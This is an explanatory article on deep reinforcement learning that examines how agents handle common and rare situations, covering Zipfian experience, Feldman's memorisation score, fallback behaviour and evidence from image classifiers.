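# Common and rare situations in deep reinforcement learning: generalisation, memorisation and robustness

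## How a deep reinforcement-learning agent learns, and what makes a situation rare

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that carry out tasks on a computer. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers does the learning. Such a system meets some situations more often than others, and the rare ones can be the important ones. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning* (2022). The car sees lane markers more often than people in the road, but its choice of action matters more when people are there.

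### The learning loop

Researchers call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. The policy is the function that maps the agent's observations to its actions. In one task that Chan and colleagues built, the agent stands in a simulated room with three objects. It observes the pixels of a first-person view and a written instruction to lift one of them. Lifting the right object earns a reward of 1 and lifting a wrong one earns 0. Either outcome ends the episode, which is one complete run of the task.

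Training aims at a high return, the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the quicker route is worth more.

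If there were only a few possible situations, an agent could store what it learns in a table with one entry per situation. Each entry would change only when the agent visited that situation and would not help in any other. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights. In each gradient step, the training algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would affect a measure of error or return, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve that measure. Because the same weights are used for every input, a step taken for one situation also alters the agent's response to others. This can allow an agent to act sensibly in a room it has never seen, but it also means that steps taken for common situations can undo what the agent learned from a rare one.

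Two families of methods supply these steps. Temporal-difference learning trains the agent to predict return. After each move from a state s to a state s′, the algorithm shifts the old estimate V(s) towards the reward just received plus the agent's discounted estimate for the new state, using the rule V(s) ← V(s) + η(r + γV(s′) − V(s)), where η sets the size of the step. If the agent has such an estimate for each available action, it can take the action with the highest estimate.

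Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly. The agent tries actions, and the algorithm records the return that follows and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high return become more likely. These updates are very noisy on their own, so many systems combine policy-gradient and value-based methods, using a learned estimate of return to reduce the noise.

Under either method, the agent learns only from situations it gets into, so an agent that never opens a certain door learns nothing from what is behind it. Someone training a photo classifier can fix the collection of photos in advance, but in deep reinforcement learning the agent's own policy generates the data, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

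### How skewed experience can be

A common model of uneven experience is the Zipfian distribution. Rank the situations from commonest to rarest; the situation of rank x then has probability

p(x) = (1/Z)(1/x^α)

where Z is the sum of 1/x^α over all ranks, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent α sets the skew. At α = 0 all situations are equally likely, and at α = 1 frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is for words in a language.

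Chan and colleagues set α = 3 for the 50 objects of the lifting task, so Z is 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … + 1/125,000, or about 1.202. The most common object therefore comes up in 1/1.202, or about 83%, of single draws. The second most common comes up in 10% and the third in 3%. The object of rank 50 comes up about 7 times in a million draws, and the ten rarest together come up about 9 times in 100,000. The few most common objects are the head of this distribution, and the many rare ones are its tail.

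Modest changes in the exponent make a large difference to the tail. Chan and colleagues used other settings elsewhere in their test environments, and the formula gives these shares:

| What varies | α | Share of the commonest | Share of the rarest fifth, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 objects to lift | 3 | 83% | 0.009% |
| 50 objects to put somewhere | 2 | 62% | 0.3% |
| 20 maps | 2 | 63% | 0.7% |
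| 30 tasks | 1 | 25% | 5.5% |

An agent that spends a twentieth of its training on the six rarest tasks still gets a lot of practice at them. The ten rarest objects in the lifting task are much rarer than those tasks.

### The unit of counting

These figures depend on what one counts. In the lifting task, every room holds three different objects, drawn one after another from the skewed distribution, and the instruction names one of them at random. The most common object is therefore in more than 99% of the rooms but is the target in only about a third of the episodes. One of the ten rarest objects is present in roughly one room in 600, about 18 times the single-draw figure, because once the most common object has been drawn, the remaining draws must pick other objects.

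Positions and orientations also vary at random, so the exact state of the room almost never repeats. An episode with the instruction to lift the object of rank 47 has a rare object, a common task and a nearly unique state. If we judged rarity by raw states, every situation would be rare, and the term would no longer distinguish between them.

A combination can be new to an agent even if the agent has practised each part separately. In a harder version of the task, the agent must put an object on a piece of furniture or in a box. Chan and colleagues trained this skill only on the ten most frequent objects. The agent practised lifting rare objects but never practised putting them anywhere. Counted by combination, putting a rare object somewhere has a frequency of zero, and success would require generalising to something new.

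A common category can also contain rare cases. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* (Weiss, 2012) gives the example of medical records labelled "sick" and "healthy", in which sick patients may be plentiful but those with botulism very few. People can count such cases only if they know beforehand which distinctions matter, and in real problems they often don't. Weiss's earlier article, *Mining with Rarity*, notes that rarity only has a meaning relative to some distribution. The distribution in training may differ from the one in the world, so an event that is frequent in use can still be rare in the agent's training.

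### Scarcity, imbalance and sparse reward

"Rare" can mean that the agent has met a situation few times (scarcity) or that the situation makes up a small share of what the agent has met (imbalance). Suppose an agent encounters a locked door 100 times. If its whole training consists of 200 encounters, locked doors are scarce, like everything else in its training, but there is no imbalance because they make up half of its experience. If its training runs to a million encounters, the same 100 make up one in 10,000, and the agent has to learn about locked doors while nearly every gradient step concerns something else.

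Weiss instead holds the proportion of positive examples fixed and varies their number. A data set with 10,000 positive examples and 1,000,000 negative ones has the same ratio as a set with 10 and 1,000, but only the smaller set has too few positive examples for the learner to learn much from.

The distinction matters because the two conditions call for different remedies. *Beyond the Majority* (2026) describes a robot policy trained on many demonstrations of some tasks and few of others. Showing the policy the demonstrations of the rarer tasks more often did not help. The success rate was 26.5% with the original distribution and 25.1% at each of two strengths of rebalancing. Repetition raises a task's share of training but adds no new demonstrations. The lack of improvement is what one would expect if a shortage of demonstrations were the main obstacle, though one model on one data set cannot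 establish that.

Imbalance can also do harm on its own. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. The supply of fresh examples was unlimited, so longer training provided more examples of even the rare tasks. Narrow networks still did badly on the rare tasks, and training them up to ten times longer did not help. They had used their limited capacity for the features that reduced the average error most, and a feature's contribution to that reduction is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. Wider networks had capacity left for the rare tasks.

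Neither study used reinforcement learning. In most practical training the two conditions occur together, because with a fixed budget a smaller share means fewer encounters. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) reports that a robot policy leaned further towards the frequent task's movements as the imbalance grew, but acknowledges that its experiment measured the combined effect of greater imbalance and thinner coverage of rare tasks.

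Sparse reward is different from sparse situations. *Reinforcement Learning* uses "sparse reward" for problems in which the reward is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches some goal. A situation is sparse when the agent seldom gets into it, however much or little reward it finds there. The lifting task gives a reward only at the end of an episode, whether the object is the most common or the rarest. A driving agent could receive a reward every tenth of a second and still meet an icy bridge only once in its training.

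### Training sets, test sets and the missing tail

To find out whether an agent has learned anything beyond the situations it trained on, researchers divide the situations into a training set and a test set. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the practice with Procgen, a suite of video games in which a program generates the levels. The standard procedure trains an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and then tests it on the full range of levels, without further learning. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two results:

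generalisation gap = average return on the training levels − average return on the test levels

A small gap is desirable only if the agent also performs well. An agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly on the training and test levels. Kirk and colleagues also note that the gap is always zero when the test levels are the same as the training levels. This was long the usual arrangement in the field. Benchmarks such as the Atari games evaluate a policy in exactly the environment where it trained.

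Averaging performance over an agent's experience gives rare situations little weight. Weiss notes that in a classification problem where one class has 90% of the examples and the other 10%, performance on the larger class counts nine times as much towards overall accuracy. The imbalance is far greater when experience follows a Zipfian distribution. An agent that always succeeded with the 40 most common objects and always failed with the ten rarest would score 99.99% on single draws from its training distribution, but 80% if every object were equally likely. Chan and colleagues therefore evaluated their agents both on all situations equally and on the rarest fifth alone, where agents with near-perfect training scores did much worse.

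Performance in rare situations has to be scored separately, even when an agent is tested on levels it did not train on. Procgen's 200 training levels are all equally likely, so the gap between training and test scores measures how well an agent copes with new levels but is a poor measure of how it copes with rare situations. If the training and test levels had the same strongly skewed distribution, rare situations would barely affect either average score, and an agent that failed in them could still show a gap near zero.

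### The account in two claims

The idea that models learn common and rare cases differently comes largely from work outside reinforcement learning. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* argues that networks tend to learn structure shared by many examples faster than the peculiarities of any one example, because shared structure gets more frequent and more consistent gradient updates. It adds that a rare exception, such as the penguin among birds, may fit the shared structure badly, and that storing it separately can protect the rule that works for the rest. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) makes the related argument that a learner may need to memorise rare and atypical examples to come close to the best achievable accuracy.

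Networks do not always store rare cases, however. The narrow networks that Huang and colleagues trained performed poorly on rare tasks despite having unlimited examples of them, which is a failure to learn rather than memorisation. Applied to agents that learn from reward, the account consists of two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a deep reinforcement-learning agent learns general rules from the few situations that make up most of its experience, and that these rules also work in situations absent from its training. The second is that, for the many situations it rarely meets, the agent at best memorises separate answers, each of which works only because that exact situation was in the training data.

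## What it means to generalise, to memorise, and to do neither

An agent that lifts a rare object correctly may be following a rule it learned from other objects, or it may have memorised how to lift that object alone. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we need to know how the agent would have done if it had never trained on that object.

### The memorisation score

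Vitaly Feldman turned this question into a definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, for models that assign labels to examples. Take a training procedure A, a training set S, and an example i in S with input xᵢ and correct label yᵢ. The memorisation score is

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without i]

where h is the trained model. The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the network's initial weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different models.

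Suppose a photo collection contains a single picture of a rare bird. Models trained on the full collection label it correctly in 95% of runs, and models trained without it do so in 10%, so the score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. For an ordinary picture of a pigeon, the figures might be 95% and 93%, which gives a score of 0.02. Models trained on the full collection are equally accurate on both pictures, but only the rare bird had to be in the training set for them to label it reliably. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5, though this cut-off is a convention and the score is a matter of degree.

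Computing the score directly from its definition would require retraining many times for every example. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis's survey of definitions of memorisation, *SoK* (2023), describes a method that requires less computation, in which each run leaves out many examples at random. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to text. It trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and for every document compared the models trained on it with those that were not. A news item written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. A stock-market notice with many near-identical copies scored 0.04, because removing one copy left the others in place. Feldman's theorem about long-tailed data and later measurements on images use the same score.

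### Leaving out a level instead of an example

For an agent, the natural replacement for an example is a situation c, such as a level, a task or an instruction, and the replacement for a correct label is success:

mem(c) = Pr[success in c | trained with c] − Pr[success in c | trained without c]

In the lifting task, this would mean training several agents on all 50 objects and several more without the object of rank 47, then asking all of them to lift that object. The experimenter has to decide whether to leave out only the instruction to lift it, so that the second group still sees it lying beside their targets, or to remove it from that group's rooms altogether.

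The average score can be estimated roughly without leaving out levels one by one, because new levels from the same generator can stand in for left-out training levels. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) used 128 mazes with invisible walls and an invisible goal to train an agent with a memory. Such an agent can work out from its own movements which maze it is in and then follow the route for that maze. It succeeded in 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy in new ones, so the average score must have been high. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the general point that training on a finite set of levels encourages an agent to encode which level it is in, along with the best policy for that level.

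The definition is less precise for agents. An agent's own policy generates its training data, so leaving out one level also changes what the agent experiences in the others. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two questions that coincide when the data are fixed. One is how the final policy would differ if the agent had skipped a single update but its later experience stayed as recorded. The other is how the policy would differ if the altered agent went on to collect its own experience.

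Rege proves that the answers can have opposite signs, even for a learner that makes only two choices between two options. Suppose it tries the worse option and gets no reward. If the later record is held constant, ignoring that trial appears to improve the final policy. If the learner can act again, ignoring the trial makes the final policy worse, because getting no reward moved the learner towards the better option. Rege also shows that the difference between the answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate when updates are small and the policy keeps trying every action.

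*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the influence of pieces of training data for two simulated walking robots, once with their effect on later data collection and once without it, and compared the estimates with actual retraining. The correlation was 0.192 with the effect and 0.191 without it on one robot, and 0.218 either way on the other. Including the effect therefore made almost no difference, although correlations of about 0.2 mean that neither version predicted the results of retraining well. The comparison also covered only two consecutive rounds of training. Removing a level from the whole of training is a much larger change, and the safest way to measure its effect is to retrain from the start and let the agent collect all its data again.

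A level also contains many states. An agent might cross 20 rooms using a general rule for doorways but rely on a stored answer at one fork. If that level were left out of training, its success there could drop to zero, and the whole level would be scored as memorised when only one decision was. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, built an environment small enough to avoid this problem. Their agent starts at one end of a cross-shaped grid and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own starting point and background colour, so the colour alone determines the right move. The agent learned all four levels perfectly but failed when the background was a new colour.

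### Overfitting, recall and the generalisation gap

A model overfits when further training improves its performance on the training cases but worsens it on new ones. Usynin and colleagues argue that overfitting is not the same as memorisation, because storing particular examples can improve performance on new ones, and memorisation usually starts before overfitting does.

Word-for-word recall is not a reliable sign of memorisation either. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting from 1 to 1000, which a language model can do without having seen the whole sequence written out, because it can continue the pattern.

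They also trained a model on an artificial language and followed three strings of different frequency. Judged by recall, the model memorised the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. When they instead measured memorisation by comparison with a model that had not trained on the string, the rarest string came first. A frequent string shares more of its grammar with other strings, so a model can come close to producing it without having trained on it. The claim that models memorise rare cases can therefore hold under Feldman's score while a recall test on the same model suggests the opposite.

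The generalisation gap is more closely related to the score. When training and test cases come from the same distribution, the expected gap in accuracy equals the average memorisation score, apart from a negligible difference of one example in the size of the training set. But the average does not show which levels the agent memorised. If 10 levels out of 100 have a score of 0.85 and the other 90 have 0.02, the average is about 0.10. It would be the same if all 100 levels had a score of 0.10, and by Feldman's cut-off the agent would then have memorised none of them. The gap can also be large without memorisation if the test levels come from a different distribution, for example one with slippery floors.

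### Four outcomes in a rare situation

An agent that has encountered a situation a few times in training can end up in one of four conditions. To tell them apart, we need to measure success rates and examine what the agent does when it fails.

| Outcome | Trained with the situation | Trained without it | Further observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shared rule | Succeeds | Succeeds | Still succeeds in variants that call for a different action |
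| Stored answer | Succeeds | Fails | Success depends on this situation having been in training |
| Fallback on common behaviour | Fails | Fails | The wrong action is the right one for a frequent situation |
| No competence | Fails | Fails | Actions are no better than chance and match no frequent situation |

The score is high only for a stored answer. It is near zero for a correct shared rule, but also for both kinds of failure, so a low score is evidence of generalisation only if the success rates are high. For example, the hardest texts in Zhang and colleagues' collections, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, had low scores because even models trained on them could not predict them.

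*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often fall back towards a constant, roughly the best guess it could make without seeing the input. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that such a default can be more dangerous than a wild answer because it looks plausible. These results concern prediction networks, but agents can fail in a similar way.

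Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze where a coloured signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. The agents learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so they could choose a goal based on their position and no longer needed to remember the signal. When the experimenters added ice that pushed the agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer choose the correct goal.

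An experimenter can confirm fallback by changing which situation is common. If agents that practised mostly with a ball lift the ball when the instruction names a rare object, and agents that practised mostly with a cup lift the cup, then the error follows the frequent situation, which indicates fallback. Errors scattered over all the objects would point to no competence. Fallback can look like a correct rule when the common action is also right in the rare situation, so the table specifies variants in which the right action differs.

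In both fallback and a lack of competence, the agent has no working answer for the rare situation, so neither is memorisation. People who state the account loosely count both as memorisation anyway, often because any failure outside familiar conditions seems to show that the agent "just memorised". Some of the literature also uses the word this broadly. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) mentions work that classes shortcut learning, the reliance on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer, as "heuristic memorization". The difference matters in practice because a stored answer works if the same situation comes up again, whereas an agent that falls back on common behaviour will fail even then.

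### Hard cases

The leave-one-out score is of little use for identifying memorisation when an agent trains on a single fixed maze. Leaving out that maze leaves nothing to train on, so any successful agent gets a high score. This includes an agent that replays a fixed list of moves, which seems the clearest case of memorisation, but also one that learned to steer by the walls.

Disturbing the agent is more informative. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) did this with the Brute, a program with no neural network that records the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one. Replaying a sequence can work well because the Atari games in the study play out identically whenever the actions are the same. The study then made the games repeat the previous action a quarter of the time instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score in Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308,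 while the score of DQN, a deep network trained by temporal-difference learning, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123.

An agent that passes this test is responding to what is on the screen, but its skill may not extend to other levels. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda game came close to the maximum score on that level but often did worse than a random policy on others.

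A different difficulty arises in states that an agent could reach but almost never does. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) divides the valid states of an environment into three sets. On-policy states are those the agent meets with more than some small probability when it follows its own policy from the start. Off-policy states are those that another policy would reach but the agent's own does not. Unreachable states are those that no policy can reach from the permitted starting points. Witty and colleagues call good performance in these sets repetition, interpolation and extrapolation respectively.

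Only unreachable states are certain to be new to an agent. It may have visited off-policy states while exploring earlier in training, so good performance in them does not prove that it generalises. Witty and colleagues note that even a lookup table could pass the tests of repetition and interpolation if the agent had explored enough.

In the game Amidar, the player fills in line segments on a board while avoiding enemies. When researchers filled in one segment beforehand, the agent had less to do, but in one example its reward fell by a factor of ten. After changes like this, or a change of starting position, the agent mostly stood still. It was clearly neither applying a shared rule nor recalling a stored answer. Standing still could be a fallback or a lack of any competence in these states. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether it was common and useful in ordinary play.

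*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives an example of an off-policy state. An agent has to carry a key from one end of a corridor to a door at the other. Once it has learned the task, it always has the key when it gets near the door, so it can choose its moves by location alone. If it then starts beside the door without the key, it heads for the door anyway. It could have reached this state in training by walking straight to the door, but its policy stopped taking that route. This is fallback, even though the state may well appear somewhere in the training record.

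Reachability also affects whether a situation has been left out of training. In a four-room grid that Weltevrede and colleagues used, a level with a new starting position is still reachable if a training level has the same doorways and goal, because the agent can walk to that position from elsewhere. The agent could then encounter the situation during training even if no training level started there.

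Memorisation is still hard to separate from generalisation when a stored answer also applies to similar examples. Feldman assumes that what a model learns from one example affects its predictions for similar ones, and calls this coupling. If a model copies the label of the most similar stored example, a single photo of a rare bird can determine the label for every photo of that species. The model has memorised the photo, and it also generalises to new photos of the species.

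Whether an agent generalises or memorises depends on whether the unit is a room, an object or a single episode. An agent may lift the object of rank 47 in a room it has never seen because it trained on a few episodes with that object in other rooms. This agent generalises to new rooms but memorises the object. Leaving out one of those episodes would change little, because the others provide similar training, but leaving out all of them could produce a high memorisation score.

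A related measure, which Usynin and colleagues call cross-influence, is the change in performance on one case when a different case is left out of training. It shows how far a stored answer extends. If leaving out the object of rank 47 affects only that object, the agent has stored something local. But in a game where only one training level has a locked door, an agent trained without that level fails there, so the level's score is high. If leaving the level out also makes the agent fail at locked doors in many new and quite different levels, the agent had learned a general rule from that one level.

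## Why good accuracy on a long tail requires memorising

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman argues that good generalisation can depend on memorisation, although machine learning courses usually present the two as opposites. If the data have a long tail, a learner has to memorise some of its training examples to come close to the best achievable accuracy on new ones, and many of the memorised examples will turn out to be useless. The argument is about models that assign labels, such as photo classifiers, but it also gives a reason to expect an agent to store answers for rare situations.

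### From a long tail to stored answers

Feldman treats photos labelled "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few are common and many are rare, and the learner does not know beforehand how frequent each one is. In a sample of n photos, some subpopulations will appear exactly once and others not at all. The only example from a subpopulation in the sample is called a singleton.

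The argument also assumes that the learner cannot infer the label of a rare subpopulation from the rest of the data. Photos of sparrows and gulls, for example, may give it no reason to label a kiwi as a bird. The argument applies whether there is no pattern to find or the pattern is too hard for the learner to compute. But once the model has fitted one labelled kiwi photo, meaning it gives the photo its training label, coupling makes it likely to label other kiwis correctly too.

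A learner cannot tell how common a singleton's subpopulation is from that one example. The subpopulation may make up about one in n of all cases, which makes it likely to turn up again in a test set of similar size. The singleton may also be an outlier, from a subpopulation so rare that the model will almost never encounter it again.

The goal is a low average error on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Fitting a useful singleton lowers that error, while fitting an outlier barely changes it. Since the learner cannot distinguish them, it does best by fitting both.

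One of Feldman's examples illustrates the trade-off, here with a sample size of 1,000 and two equally likely labels. Half of all cases come from 500 subpopulations with a frequency of one in 1,000 each, and the other half from 500,000 subpopulations with a frequency of one in a million each. A sample will contain about 184 singletons from the more frequent subpopulations and about 500 outliers from the rarer ones. Compared with guessing, fitting the 184 singletons lowers the average error by about 9 percentage points, while fitting the 500 outliers lowers it by less than 0.03 points. The learner has to fit all 684 examples to get the 9-point reduction.

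Wrong labels complicate this only a little. Fitting a singleton still helps if its given label is more likely to be correct than any other, though the benefit shrinks as the gap in probability narrows. But fitting a mislabelled photo from a common subpopulation can do harm, because the model could have learned the right label from the other photos. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) limits the benefit of memorisation to data with few wrong labels, and adds that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical data sets.

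### The cost of leaving an example unfitted

Feldman proves a lower bound on the error of any learner in this setting:

expected error ≥ optimal error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong)

The optimal error is the lowest that any learner could achieve from the same amount of data, so it is usually well above zero. The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples:

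τ₁ = E[p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here p is the frequency of a subpopulation and E is the average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a subpopulation of frequency p appears exactly once is proportional to p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula averages the frequencies, weighted by that chance. In the simplest version of the theory, a model that gets a singleton wrong gets its whole subpopulation wrong, and τ₁ is the share of new cases this affects on average. If coupling is weaker, the added error shrinks in proportion.

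Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which subpopulation frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution with exponent 1. The most common subpopulation should appear about 4,400 times, and the 4,400th most common about once. Roughly 37,000 subpopulations never appear. About 8,500 examples, or 17% of the sample, are the only example from their subpopulation.

In this case τ₁ is about 0.47/n. One might expect 1/n for something that appeared once in n examples, but the average is lower because many singletons come from very rare subpopulations that happened to turn up. The rarest of all has a frequency of only 0.09/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that refuses to fit singletons still guesses a tenth of them correctly, so its extra error is

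8,500 × (0.47/50,000) × 0.9 ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points. This comes on top of an optimal error of about 15%.

The 15% comes from subpopulations missing from the sample, for which even the best learner has to guess. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next case belongs to an unseen subpopulation is about equal to the share of singletons in the sample. This is because a subpopulation of frequency p adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected share of singletons and p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected unseen probability, and these are nearly equal when p is small. In Feldman's example, about 17% of new cases therefore come from unseen subpopulations. Guessing among ten classes gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which gives 0.17 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15.

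The estimate is accurate for samples of this size. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case average squared error is at most 0.6179/n, where n is the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 percentage points. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the same estimate in an argument about false statements by language models.

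The bound describes what a learner needs for near-optimal accuracy, which a real network may not reach. The narrow networks that Huang and colleagues trained, for example, did not reach it on rare tasks. How much accuracy a learner loses by ignoring singletons also depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman proves that the loss is negligible if no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, even when there are many singletons, because nearly all of them are then outliers.

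A very steep distribution also weakens the case for memorising. In the lifting task of Chan and colleagues, the 30 rarest objects together make up only 0.08% of single draws, so memorising them would barely lower an agent's average error.

### Evidence from image classifiers

The theory predicts that classifying some test images correctly depends on having memorised a single training image. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such test images in ImageNet (a large set of photos in 1,000 classes), CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of the other two, giving each network a random 70% of the training images.

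An image's memorisation score came from comparing the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. The same comparison gave the image's influence on each test image, which is how much training on the first raised the probability of a correct answer on the second.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures, as the theory predicts. Retraining without that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6.

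Feldman and Zhang then searched for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. Most of the test images they found depended on only one training image:

| Collection | Strongly influenced test images | Share of test set | Of these, influenced by one training image |
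|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

These effects are small on ImageNet. The memorised images make up nearly a third of the training set, yet removing them lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points more than removing random ones. This also removes any general information the images contain, so not all of the 3.4-point drop is due to memorising. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 strong pairs on ImageNet, and more than 80% of the influences they found were below 0.4. Even if every ImageNet pair had an influence of 0.4, together they would account for only about 1.3 points of accuracy.

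The effect on CIFAR-100 is larger relative to the number of images removed. Removing the training images in its 1,015 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 strongly influenced test images, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. However, influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photos taken in the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of these. Part of the measured benefit therefore comes from how people collected the photos, and a model would gain less from memorising if its new cases were less like its old ones.

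A more direct test is to keep all the images but make memorising harder. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training image a second, random label and added an extra output layer to predict it. Random labels have no pattern, so the extra layer can predict them only if the network's internal features identify individual images. They then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded.

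On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy. It also stopped helping on ImageNet when the network trained on only a small part of the dataset. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, the network with the penalty could no longer predict those classes correctly. This fits Feldman's theory, in which memorising matters most where examples are few.

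The penalty that improved accuracy on the full ImageNet did not remove memorisation from the network, so the gain may not count against the theory. The penalty acted on the last layer, and the features in earlier layers then identified individual images more accurately than before. When Becker and colleagues penalised all twelve layers, test accuracy did not improve. Their measure of memorisation also differs from Feldman's score, since a network's features can identify a training image even if the network would have labelled it correctly without training on it.

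### Inferring a rare answer from its parts

A learner does not need to have stored a rare case if it can work out the answer from what it learned elsewhere. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows how this can happen when a rare case combines parts that the learner has seen separately.

In their experiment, each input consists of three images, and the network has to predict the sum of the images' values. Most of the images are handwritten digits. Ten are characters from other alphabets, to which the researchers assigned values from 0 to 9, and each of these appears in only one training example. The test inputs contain two of these characters, which never appear together in training.

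A network that processed each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. The loss rose to 2.87 when the researchers trained the same network with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that kept it from memorising the training data. A network that mixed the three images from its first layer had a test loss of 23, although it fitted its training data almost perfectly. A low test loss thus required both memorising the characters and an architecture that could combine them.

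Zhou and colleagues also prove a version of this result for linear models. If most training examples contain at most one rare feature, the model can learn the contributions of the common features from the other examples. Subtracting these from the answer for an example with a rare feature leaves that feature's contribution, so the model can learn it from a single occurrence. If the training answers are noisy, the estimate includes that example's noise, because there are no other examples to average it with.

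Composition greatly reduces how much a learner has to store, since 1,000 objects form 499,500 different pairs. An agent that has learned to handle each object might handle a rare pair it has never met. But the learner still has to memorise the rare parts, so Feldman's argument still applies to them. The evidence is also limited to linear models and small networks trained on correct answers. Zhou and colleagues note that memorising can hurt composition when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to appear with an unrelated one.

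A learner may also memorise a case whose answer it could have inferred. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, illustrate this with photos of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a model can label the majority correctly by looking at the background. The exceptions, such as a cow on sand, should force it to learn what the animals look like.

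Bayat and colleagues simulated a problem in which the background matched the label in 90% of the training examples. When the examples had no random features of their own, the model first relied on the background, then learned the true feature to fit the exceptions. When each example did have its own random features, the model used them to memorise the exceptions. Its training error fell to zero, so it had no remaining errors that would make it learn the true feature, and it got new exceptions wrong. They prove that a linear model behaves this way under certain conditions.

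*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a similar failure in deep networks. A small set of neurons was critical for fitting examples from minority groups, and accuracy on those groups was high in training but poor on new examples. A high memorisation score therefore shows that a particular learner depended on an example, but another might have found a rule that made the example unnecessary.

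### Side effects of storing useless examples

In Feldman's argument, fitting an outlier is harmless because its subpopulation almost never comes up again. This holds only if the stored answer does not affect the model's predictions for other cases, and Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* that it can. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small patch or random pixel noise, to a few training images of one class, then checked whether adding the pattern to test images made the network more likely to assign them to that class.

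With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough for the network to clearly associate the pattern with the class. It applied this association to images that had nothing else in common with the altered ones.

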